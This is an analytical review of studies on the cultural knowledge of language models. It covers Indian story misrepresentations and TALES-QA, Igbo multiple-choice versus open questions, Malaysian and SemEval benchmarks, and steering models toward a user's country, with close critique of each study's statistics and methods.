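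Compared with English, the number of misrepresentations rose by 56% in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, and quadrupled in nine languages with less training text, such as Odia and Marathi. Most of the additional problems were linguistic. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group of languages and 0.4 in the second.

Bhagat and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of cultural detail, since the typical story in these languages contained 8 to 11 fewer culture-specific items (words for things particular to a culture, such as a dish, garment or ritual) than the typical English one. *JuICE* reports a similar pattern in its Bengali responses and offers another possible explanation, that obvious language mistakes distract readers from subtler cultural ones.

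The size of the place mattered less, but stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people still had a median of one more misrepresentation than stories set in cities of over a million. If you picked one story of each kind at random, the small-town story would have more misrepresentations about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most in smaller places, while logical errors followed no clear trend. We would expect this pattern if the models had read less about small towns, so at least some of the errors probably come from missing knowledge.

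### Few details or many errors

A model can avoid cultural mistakes by leaving out cultural detail. To account for this, the team had GPT-4.1 list the culture-specific items in every story, then calculated the share that annotators had objected to.

| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Items per story | Items per sentence | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
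| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama had the fewest misrepresentations per story but also the fewest culture-specific items. Bhagat and colleagues describe a trade-off between two kinds of failure, in which Llama tends to write generic stories with little to get wrong, while Qwen3 and Aya include many cultural elements and misrepresent more of them.

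The table only partly supports this account. Qwen3 had the second-fewest items per story, so it is hardly an example of rich but inaccurate writing. Llama had as many items per sentence as Gemini, and its totals were low largely because its stories were short, at roughly 22 sentences compared with 41 for Gemini (items per story divided by items per sentence). Gemini had the most items, nearly the fewest misrepresentations and by far the best rating for relatability. The table also doesn't show that richer stories generally had more errors, since ranking the six models by items and by misrepresentations gives the same order for only 7 of the 15 pairs of models, about what chance would produce.

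A single model could still make more mistakes when it includes more local detail. If Qwen3 misrepresents about 11% of the items it includes, 30 more items of the same difficulty would add about three mistakes. The lower rate of cultural inaccuracies in the less detailed Indic stories is consistent with this. The team did not test it directly by asking one model for the same story with more detail and with less.

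Counting items is also a crude measure of a story's cultural richness. Gemini's stories average 87 items in about 1,000 words, or one every 11 or 12 words, so GPT-4.1 must have counted generously. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented stories. In one, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, and in the other, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice. Each then goes back to return the extra change. The Indian version would get credit for Biren, Bangalore, cricket and the samosa, although the plot is the same.

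The African readers give better evidence that generic writing is a failure even without factual errors. Ochieng and colleagues recorded mistakes, such as a story that treated umxhentso, a Xhosa dance, as a food. Sadza, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in stories for three communities outside Zimbabwe. But readers also disliked stories with nothing obviously wrong in them. One Xhosa reader said that "anybody from any culture could narrate" such a story. The researchers call this problem omission and list it alongside invented practices and details borrowed from the wrong community.

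Counting errors gives a generic story a perfect score, and an LLM judge may also fail to detect the missing cultural context. In *JuICE*, the strongest judges detected 19% to 31% of the cases where a response lacked essential cultural context, compared with 38% to 69% of cultural inaccuracies.

### From an annotation to a question

In one story set in Manipur, in north-eastern India, the Polo Ground has the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri soldier killed fighting the British in 1891. The annotator highlighted the sentence, labelled it "cultural inaccuracy" and wrote that the statue is at the Khongjom War Memorial.

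A language model then received the story, the highlighted text, the category and the comment. The model was GPT-4.1 according to the paper's main text and GPT-4o according to the appendix. It was instructed to write one question that made sense without the story and had only one possible answer, in a short-answer format if the error concerned a fact. It wrote "Where is the statue of Paona Brajabashi located in Manipur?"

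A human verifier checked whether each question was valid, had a unique answer and had a cultural element, and whether the suggested answer was right. Verifiers could rewrite questions that failed, and the team dropped those that nobody rewrote. The final set, TALES-QA, has 1,683 questions, 568 in English and 1,115 in Indic languages. The team started from 2,925 annotations, so more than 40% of the annotated problems have no question of their own.

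All six models answered every question five times, and GPT-4o compared their responses with the answer key. The team also calculated each model's accuracy on the questions from its own stories.

| Model | English, all questions | English, own errors | Indic, all questions | Indic, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
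| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| Average | 76.9% | 76.3% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

### Did the models know what they got wrong?

*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), a study of Indian oral traditions by other researchers, cites the team's conclusion as a finding that missing facts largely do not explain the misrepresentations.

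The columns for each model's own errors are the best evidence for this, because they cover only facts that the model itself got wrong. High accuracy on the full set would prove little, since a model might know the facts that other models got wrong and lack the ones it got wrong itself. In the table of four outcomes from the first section, a model's own errors all belong in the column for facts it did not apply, and the quiz separates the knowledge-application gap from missing knowledge. Taken at face value, the results imply that between 71% and 87% of the English errors belong to the gap.

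In Indic languages, the figure is only about 60% on average, and for Aya it is 36.5%, so most of Aya's errors there seem to come from missing knowledge. The paper treats Aya as an exception. Gemini's English results also deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Gemini's accuracy was 8.3 points lower on questions about its own errors than on the full set, though the paper puts this gap at about five points or less. It answered 22% of the questions about its own errors incorrectly, compared with 14% of all questions, which suggests that missing knowledge contributed to its mistakes. But Gemini made few mistakes, so this subset may contain only about 70 questions, in which case about six questions would account for the drop.

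Guessing inflates all these figures slightly. Of the 568 English questions, 165 are multiple choice and 80 are true or false. If the multiple-choice questions have three options each, a model that guessed blindly would get about 17% of the whole set right. Correcting for this reduces the English average from 77% to about 72%, and the same correction reduces the Indic average from 60% to about 54%. A question can also be easy to answer by elimination, like the one the guidelines used to show verifiers what a unique answer looks like. It asked for a famous festival celebrated in India and offered Holi, Thanksgiving and Chinese New Year.

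Ambiguous questions probably have the opposite effect and understate a model's knowledge, because a model loses the point when it gives a correct answer that is missing from the key. Two verifiers who checked the same question agreed on whether its answer was unique only 68.5% of the time. This is poor agreement, since they would have agreed 68% of the time if each had said yes to a random 80% of questions. The verifiers rewrote or rejected questions they thought ambiguous, but with agreement this low, many ambiguous questions must have survived.

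A harder problem is that some questions don't test the error in the story. One story claimed that a complex kolam, a floor drawing common in South India, showed that the woman of the house was educated. The annotator found this connection inappropriate. The resulting question gives two sentences, one linking kolam with a woman's skill and the other with her education, and asks which "presents a cliché". A model can pick the second sentence without knowing anything about kolam, and a random guess has a 50% chance of being correct. A correct answer shows at most that the model can recognise a cliché when told to look for one.

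Language mistakes raise a similar difficulty. Misspelling a college's name, or having a character buy a ticket for a school bus, does not necessarily show a lack of cultural knowledge. The requirement for a cultural element should have removed some of these cases, but the paper does not report accuracy by category, so readers can't tell how much they matter. They probably matter most in Indic languages, where linguistic errors were the most common kind.

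Testing a model only on its own errors does not help with any of these problems, because the questions are the same. They also still draw attention to the detail being tested. A model asked "Where is the statue of Paona Brajabashi?" can tell that the statue's location matters, but it had no such cue when it wrote the story. This is partly just the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation, but a question can also give away part of the answer. The pakhala question reveals that one of three dishes does not belong at the wedding, which is most of what the model needed to notice when writing the story.

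*JuICE* suggests that such hints help models a lot. It asked newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, to find errors in a response without telling them where to look. No model found more than 48% of the errors that human readers had found. This figure is not directly comparable with 77%, because the countries differ from those in the Indian study and the human readers themselves missed many errors. It would still be useful to show a model its own story and ask what is wrong with it before asking about the statue.

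Models appear to know less about India on tests that do not start from errors in stories. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 49.5% and 52.6% on questions about customs in particular regions. They lost some points because the marking was strict. When asked which colour people in western India avoid, models gave the expected answer, black on auspicious holidays, but added new moon days, mourning periods and particular weekdays. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 included extra details of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a set of questions on Indian culture, with both the questions and the grading criteria written by experts. It reports that the company's models, which then included GPT-5, had improved greatly over time but still had "substantial room for improvement".

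### Errors that might not happen twice

The most serious objection to the inference is that some of the errors may have happened by chance. The team generated the stories at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose some of its words at random, so the same prompt can produce a mistake once and not the next time. They generated each story only once and wrote questions only about the facts that were wrong in that attempt.

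Suppose a model gets each of 100 facts right 80% of the time, in both stories and quizzes. It gets 20 facts wrong in its stories, and when quizzed on those 20, it gets about 16 right. The researchers would find that it "knew" 80% of what it got wrong, even though it is equally reliable in both tasks. Its accuracy on its own errors would also be the same as its accuracy on everything else. The actual averages were close to each other too, at 76.3% on own errors and 76.9% on all English questions.

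The results rule out a simpler explanation, that a model either always knows a fact or never does, and makes mistakes only about facts it never knows. If that were true, a model's accuracy on questions made from its own errors would be close to the guessing rate. But the results can't show whether a model struggles to apply its knowledge in stories or is somewhat unreliable everywhere. To find out, the team would also need to know how often the models got the same facts right in stories, and TALES-QA contains only facts that went wrong in at least one story.

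The closest available figure to an error rate for the stories is the share of culture-specific items that annotators objected to, which ranged from 4.5% to 11.4%. Models answered a larger share of the quiz questions wrong, so the study offers no direct evidence that they succeed less often in stories than on the quiz. The comparison doesn't show that they were better at writing stories either, because a model writing a story can stick to familiar items, while the quiz covers only points that had already caused errors.

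In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) made the kind of comparison that is missing here, using general facts from Wikipedia. They asked 16 small open models for 3,000 facts, both in separate questions and in longer questions that each covered five facts on a topic. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling could not affect the results.

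Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately, and when only one of the two answers was correct, it was usually the separate one. In the longer questions, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. So even without random sampling, a model can miss facts in a longer response that it gets right when asked separately, which makes a real gap in the Indian stories more plausible. But the longer questions asked for every fact explicitly, whereas the prompt for the Manipur story did not mention a statue.

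## Igbo questions asked as multiple choice and as open questions

Bhagat and colleagues compared stories with quiz questions, some of them multiple choice. A story has no options, and removing the options from a question can lower a model's score on it. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* with 296 questions about Igbo culture. They gave eight models all the questions with four options each, and a sample of 59 again without options. On those 59, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Random guessing explains about four points of that difference. Easy options and strict marking probably explain more of it, but a wide gap remains even with the most generous scores.

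### One question in two forms

Roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The CAB-Igbo benchmark covers food, festivals and religion, family, proverbs, social customs and funerals. A native speaker and an Igbo linguist built it from community sources instead of web text. Other native speakers then checked every question, and the team revised or dropped any that these checkers disagreed on.

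One question is about the proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke", which teaches that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. The multiple-choice prompt lists this reading with three wrong ones, and the model must reply with a single letter. The open prompt contains only the question, and the model must explain the answer in two to four sentences.

Each wrong option represents a particular misunderstanding, so a model's wrong choices should show how it misunderstands the culture. For the proverb, one option says that everyone must get an equal individual portion, regardless of family hierarchy, "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Uzor and colleagues call this a Western default, because it replaces the Igbo family with Western individualism. Other wrong options substitute a custom of the Yoruba or Hausa, two other Nigerian peoples, or rely on a stereotype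 about Africa as a whole. A fourth kind describes the surface of a practice but misses its meaning. In English, however, most models got fewer than 4% of the questions wrong, which left few wrong choices to learn from.

Multiple-choice and open questions both test the knowledge directly, and they differ only in whether the model selects an answer or produces one. Comparing them does not show whether a model would apply a proverb's lesson when helping a user divide an inheritance, for example, so the gap between them is not a knowledge-application gap.

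### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. With $k$ options, its expected score $p$ is $s + (1-s)/k$. Solving for $s$ gives the standard correction for guessing:

$$s = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

For GPT-4o mini, this is (0.87 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 83%. School examiners have long used an equivalent rule, which subtracts a third of a point for every wrong answer to a four-option question. GPT-4o mini answered 154 of 177 questions correctly (59 questions in three language conditions). Subtracting a third of a point for each of the 23 wrong answers leaves about 146 points, again about 83%.

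Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can still do better than chance by ruling out some of the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". If GPT-4o mini could always discard two wrong options, it would have a 50% chance on a question it did not know, and its estimated knowledge under the same formula would be 74%.

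Hints in the options could explain the whole gap only if they were enough for GPT-4o mini to choose correctly on about 87% of the questions whose answers it didn't know. This assumes that it knew only the 2.3% of answers that it explained correctly.

Multiple choice also helps those who can recognise an answer but not recall it. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, warned against reading a corrected score as an estimate of someone's score on a written test. A pupil may pick out the correct spelling of a word without being able to spell it from memory, and theory cannot predict the size of this advantage. The 83% is therefore an estimate of what GPT-4o mini can recognise, and it is too high if the model could rule out some of the options.

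### Signs that the options were easy

Seven of the eight models scored above 96% on the English multiple-choice questions, including two Llama models with only 8 billion parameters. The exception, GPT-OSS 20B, often ran out of space while reasoning and returned no answer, but it was correct 97% of the time when it answered. All eight models are well behind current ones. Either small, old models can recognise almost everything in the benchmark, or many of the wrong options are easy to reject.

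The proverb supports the second explanation. Its Western default contains the words "strictly", "disregarding" and "absolute", and many test-takers who had never heard the proverb would still be suspicious of an option with those words. The wrong options include 292 Western defaults, almost one per question, and a model can discard many of them by favoring options that sound less Western.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how much the options reveal by training a small model to pick the correct one without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which chance is 25%, and 41% on a version with ten options, where chance is 10%. These scores don't show how much a model relies on the options when it can also see the question. The same experiment on CAB-Igbo would help explain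 the near-perfect English scores.

A model can also use the options more legitimately, to infer what the question is about. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a clear shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is about recycling.

Better wrong options might narrow the gap between the formats. *Can Free-Response Questions Be Approximated by Multiple-Choice Equivalents?* (2016) found a good match in physics tests when the wrong options came from research into students' common mistakes. Uzor and colleagues derived their wrong options from a scheme of likely misunderstandings. But in the open English answers, the most common problem was invented information, followed by shallow description, then Western defaults. Wrong options taken from the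 models' explanations would probably be harder to reject.

### What counted as fully correct

An Igbo linguist scored 1,415 open answers from 0 to 2 on each of four dimensions. Epistemic fidelity is whether the content is accurate and specific to Igbo culture. Representational richness is its depth and nuance. Linguistic quality covers grammar and fluency, and pragmatic proficiency is whether the answer suits the context. An answer is "fully correct" if it scored 2 for epistemic fidelity, which the rubric defines as "completely accurate and culturally specific".

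This threshold is strict, but partial credit hardly changes the result. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.062 out of 2 for epistemic fidelity. Over 177 answers, that comes to 11 points, or four fully correct answers and three partly correct ones. Counting both raises its success rate from 2.3% to 4.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, answered 26.0% of the open questions fully correctly (46 answers), compared with 97.2% in multiple choice. Two more of its open answers were partly correct.

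The linguist gave these two models surprisingly few middle scores. Most explanations contain several claims, and a model that got each of five claims right 80% of the time would get all five right only 33% of the time, so we would expect many answers to be partly correct. The guidelines were to choose the lower score when in doubt, and one invented detail may have been enough to reduce an otherwise sound answer to zero. If so, the scores do not distinguish between a model with no knowledge of a proverb and one that explains it well but adds something false.

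The linguist also seems not to have judged the other dimensions separately. Fidelity and richness scores were identical for every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be rich, since its detail would rest on a mistake. But that doesn't explain why no answer was accurate but brief, especially with a limit of four sentences. The scores for pragmatic proficiency also seem to follow from the others. GPT-4o mini's average was 1.023, exactly what it would get if its fully correct answers scored 2 and all the others scored 1. The same is true of Gemini's 1.260. In practice, the rubric may measure only cultural accuracy and command of the language.

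Some questions may also make less sense without their options. One published example asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death in Igbo tradition. If the open version kept this wording, it referred to a list that was no longer there. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two science and general knowledge tests, more than half of the questions were too vague on their own or had more than one correct answer.

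The sample of 59 questions is small, but a difference of 85 points is far too large to come from the choice of questions. Under the same multiple-choice conditions, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on the full set and 87.0% on the sample, so the sample was slightly harder than average. The more serious limitation, which Uzor and colleagues acknowledge, is that a single person scored the explanations.

### Can a language model do the scoring?

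Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the other seven models' answers with the same rubric. Its agreement with the linguist was 0.83 on linguistic quality but only 0.11 on epistemic fidelity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its average fidelity score was 0.574, over ten times the linguist's 0.054. Gemini matched 60% of the linguist's fidelity scores, while a judge that scored every answer 0 would have matched at least 94%, because the linguist gave nearly every answer a 0.

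With only one human rater, this comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from errors by Gemini. Gemini gave GPT-4o mini 0.672 out of 2 for fidelity, or 34% of the maximum, compared with 3% from the linguist. Even 34% is nearly 50 points below the corrected multiple-choice score of 83%. The open-question score is therefore lower with either rater, though the size of the gap depends on which one is used.

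Model judges can also be stricter than human raters. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring, GPT-5.2 scored answers in ten African languages lower than native speakers did. Its scores were closest to theirs on coherence and naturalness, so here too the judge was more reliable on fluency. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of such judges, includes a study in which they were worse than human annotators at understanding cultural common sense.

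Newer models still have trouble finding cultural errors on their own. The best judge in *JuICE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51 (F1 is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms). When asked whether single sentences contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time, but this was mainly because most sentences had no error, and it found only 24% of the faulty ones. Giving another judge, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each kind of error raised its F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.44.

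Judges do much better when they can compare a response with a correct answer. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the true scores was 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. On science and general knowledge questions, when leading models judged without the correct answer, more than 80% of their errors were wrong responses that they accepted.

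A similar approach seems to work for culture. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether responses fitted a documented norm, and human annotators agreed with them about 86% of the time (0.72 and 0.73 on the chance-corrected scale). The judges were slightly stricter than the humans. The correct option for each CAB-Igbo question could serve as the reference, but a short reference would not help a judge notice a false detail about something the reference doesn't mention.

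### English and Igbo

Uzor and colleagues used three language conditions: everything in English, an Igbo question with English instructions, and everything in Igbo. The table leaves out GPT-OSS 20B because it gave many empty responses. AfriqueQwen is a model trained specifically on African languages.

| Model | Multiple choice: English | Igbo question | All Igbo | Open score (of 8): English | Igbo question | All Igbo |
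|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 90.7% | 74.4% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.1% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 60.0% | 51.5% | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

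The largest drop was for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 91.6% when only the questions were in Igbo and 46.1% when the instructions were in Igbo as well. The questions were the same both times, so the model must have had trouble with the instructions, and the drop has little to do with culture. A linguist later found minor problems with the instructions' phrasing.

Multiple-choice scores also changed when the prompt told a model to answer as a particular person from Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo-speaking states. These personas, such as a professor or a widow, raised Llama 3.1 8B's average by about 10 points and lowered AfriqueQwen's by 5.5. The personas contained no answers, so Llama must have been able to recognise more than its original score reflected.

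Asking the open questions in Igbo instead of English significantly reduced the linguistic quality of five models' answers but the cultural accuracy of only one model's. The two small Llama models often repeated the same few words. Uzor and colleagues conclude that most models already lacked the knowledge in English. That may be right, but the accuracy scores in English were so low that they could hardly have fallen further.

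Gemini's accuracy score rose from 0.24 in English to 0.58 with Igbo questions and 0.78 with everything in Igbo. These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language". Gemini could explain things in Igbo that it got wrong in English, perhaps because a proverb or ritual term is easier to recognise in its original wording. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that English prompts brought out more cultural detail in their short texts.

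### Asking for every correct statement

Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, tried to make guessing harder without asking for an explanation. They wrote 1,326 questions about Malaysia in Malay, each in two versions. One example lists four statements about traditional food:

- People usually serve nasi lemak, a rice dish, with sambal (chilli paste) and egg.
- Satay comes from Thailand.
- People often prepare rendang, a meat dish, for celebrations.
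- Traditional kuih (small cakes) are popular only in Sabah.

The first and third statements are correct. In the ordinary version, the model chooses from four combinations of statements, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. In the harder version, the model must list every correct statement itself. Four statements can form 15 non-empty sets, so the chance falls to 6.7%. In other questions, the model must put events in order or match items in two lists, which makes guessing harder still.

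The ordinary version is also easier than its 25% chance of a correct guess suggests. A model can eliminate two of the four combinations using only the fact that satay is not from Thailand. The remaining two differ only on the last statement, about kuih, so the question requires no knowledge of nasi lemak or rendang.

All 14 models scored 17 to 43 points lower on the harder version. GPT-4o fell from 67.9% to 38.4%. After correcting for guessing, its first score is about 57% and its second is between 34% and 38%, depending on the mix of question types. The correction shrinks the gap from 29 points to roughly 19 to 23, so guessing explains a larger part of the gap than in CAB-Igbo.

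All-or-nothing marking probably explains much of the rest. A model that judged each of four statements correctly 79% of the time would get the whole set right about 39% of the time. Some models also failed to present their answers properly. MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, rose from 19.5% to 38.3% when it had to use a fixed output format, while DeepSeek-V3 could not follow the format and fell from 37.2% to 2.9%.

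In the harder version, which Hew and colleagues call "open-ended", the model is still given the statements and only has to judge them. It is a better multiple-choice test, but it doesn't test whether the model can produce the facts.

### Short answers and newer models

Short-answer questions offer no options to choose from and don't require an explanation. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) was a competition with everyday questions, such as when people in a region usually have dinner. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% in multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers, though the two averages cover different sets of countries. The gap is similar for individual countries. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 99% in multiple choice and 57% on short answers for Bulgaria, and 85% and 43% for Morocco.

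These gaps are much smaller than the one in CAB-Igbo, which suggests that having to explain a practice makes a question much harder. Part of the difference between multiple choice and short answers also comes from scoring. The organisers accepted a short answer only if it matched one from local people after some tidying of word forms. When one team had people check its Persian answers, its system scored 18 points higher than it had under automatic scoring. The best-ranked system on short answers used GPT-5.2 and looked up regional information, yet it only tied with GPT-4.1 used on its own.

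Other studies have found similar drops. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images in 15 African languages, including Igbo. Every model, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse without answer options, even in English. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of mythology, average accuracy was 67% with ten options and 26% without options.

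Format can greatly affect scores even when the model only has to select an answer. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dishes and how people cook them, using both four-option and yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% with four options but 72.5% on yes-or-no questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 95.4% and 81.4%. Here the correction for guessing widens the gap, because random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but only a quarter of the four-option ones. The corrected scores are about 95% and 45% for Claude, and 94% and 63% for GPT-5.5.

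Zeng and colleagues call this a knowledge-application gap, but accept that comparing the two formats cannot rule out an effect of format alone. A simpler explanation is that a model given four options only has to pick the best match, whereas a yes-or-no question requires it to decide whether one match is good enough.

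## Questions whose language is the only clue to the country

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". GPT-4o could give the local answer but did not when the language of the question was the only clue to the country.

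The Igbo questions made the culture clear in both formats. But people who ask a chatbot something in their own language often leave out the country because it is obvious to them. The pumpkin question is as direct as a quiz question, and the only difference is that the model has to infer the culture.

### With and without the country

Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference between the two results the explicit-implicit localization gap. They measured it with about 12,000 two-option questions, most of which pair an American answer with one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Some ask which of two names, such as Sergey or Bill, the user is more likely to have. Others ask whether the user lives in Chicago or Istanbul, or whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here". Each question has four versions.

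| | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | What is the most common alcoholic drink around here? | I live in Turkey. What is the most common alcoholic drink around here? |
| **Turkish** | The same question in Turkish | The same sentence and question in Turkish |

The gap compares the top right version with the bottom left one:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{English, country stated}) - P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{local language, country not stated})$$

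If a model gives the answer that fits Turkey to 90% of questions in English that begin "I live in Turkey", and to 60% of questions in Turkish without that sentence, the gap is 30 percentage points.

The team tested seven models, all now obsolete. The gap was usually above 10 points, and larger models had smaller gaps. It fell from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali.

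The two versions in the formula differ in language as well as in whether they state the country. A model that is weak in Bengali will do worse on a Bengali question even if it correctly infers the user's country, and this could account for much of Aya's 68 points.

The other versions help separate the two effects. For the American questions, both versions are in English and differ only in whether they state the country. Stating it raised Gemma 2 9B's share of American answers from 60% to 90%. For the other four countries, the average share of local answers rose by almost the same amount, from 58% to 89%. Gemma gave local answers most consistently when the question was in the local language and stated the country. The switch to English therefore explains little or none of Gemma's gap.

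The effect of stating the country depends much more on the kind of question. Stating it raised Gemma's share of local answers from 43% to 100% for cities and from 61% to 91% for names. On questions that OpenAI's o1-preview had written about food, drink, traditions and laws, the share rose from 56% to 79%. On CulturalBench, a set of questions from earlier research, it rose only from 75% to 86%.

Names and cities make up 60% of the questions. Once the prompt contains "I live in Turkey", a model needs only geography to choose Istanbul over Chicago, so the large gap for cities mostly measures how much that sentence reveals about the answer. The 11-point gap on CulturalBench better indicates how much cultural knowledge went unused.

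Gemma's averages do not show a strong lean toward America, although Veselovsky and colleagues describe models as defaulting to English-centric answers. Even when the question did not state the country, Gemma gave the local answer slightly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. In a follow-up test with five options, one from each country, Gemma chose the American option for 22% of the English questions that did not state a country, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

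When the question did not name a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. Declining is sensible when a stranger asks where they live, but the analysis includes these refusals, which widens GPT-4o's gap.

When the team put a single word in front of the question, such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul" for Turkey, the gap shrank greatly for every model and language, so a full sentence about the user's home was unnecessary. A longer conversation is likely to contain several such clues, although models do not always use them.

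### What naming the country does to stories

If stating the country works so well, users or developers could do it every time. Veselovsky and colleagues looked for side effects using 24 writing prompts, including requests for a story about a boy and his kite, a recipe for a local dish and a sport for the moon. Each model responded 30 times to every prompt in each language, with and without the country stated.

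Naming the country made responses to the same prompt more alike, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, for all five models tested. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.298 to 0.323 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, an increase about the size of the margin of error.

Some increase in similarity is unavoidable, because 30 kite stories set in Turkey share at least their setting. Liu and Shu also found that longer texts can score as more similar, which is another reason to be cautious about differences this small.

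The team also had GPT-4o compare pairs of Gemma 2 9B's responses and decide which was more stereotypical and which was more faithful to the culture. Averaged over the four languages other than English, the stereotyping score rose from 0.01 when the prompt didn't name the country to 0.17 when it did, and the faithfulness score rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

The near-zero stereotyping score is unimpressive because stories with no particular setting, like the generic Indian story about a kite, contain little cultural detail to get wrong. Stating the country added cultural detail, some of which GPT-4o judged faithful and some clichéd. Several prompts, such as those about photosynthesis and the Titanic, also leave little room for local culture.

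### Steering toward a country

Veselovsky and colleagues tried to get the benefit of stating the country without these costs by changing the model's internal activations. They ran many questions through Gemma 2 9B twice, once with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and once without it. At a chosen layer, they recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

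$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of prompts with the country, $D^-$ is the set without it, and $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and the steering vector $v$ is roughly the effect of stating the country. While Gemma writes its response to a new prompt, the researchers add the vector to its activations, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

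$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

If a layer had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it, the vector would be (2, −1). With a strength of 2, the researchers would add (4, −2) at each step.

To find suitable layers, they copied activations from one prompt into another and checked when the answer became local. This worked best in the later-middle layers, from about the 23rd to the 30th. They then tried a range of layers and strengths and reported the best combination for each country, which probably inflates the results a little.

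For the four countries other than the United States, steering raised the share of local answers from 58% to 72%, compared with 89% when the prompt stated the country. A vector made only from questions about names also raised the local share for cities from 43% to 67%. On CulturalBench it made almost no difference (75% and 77%).

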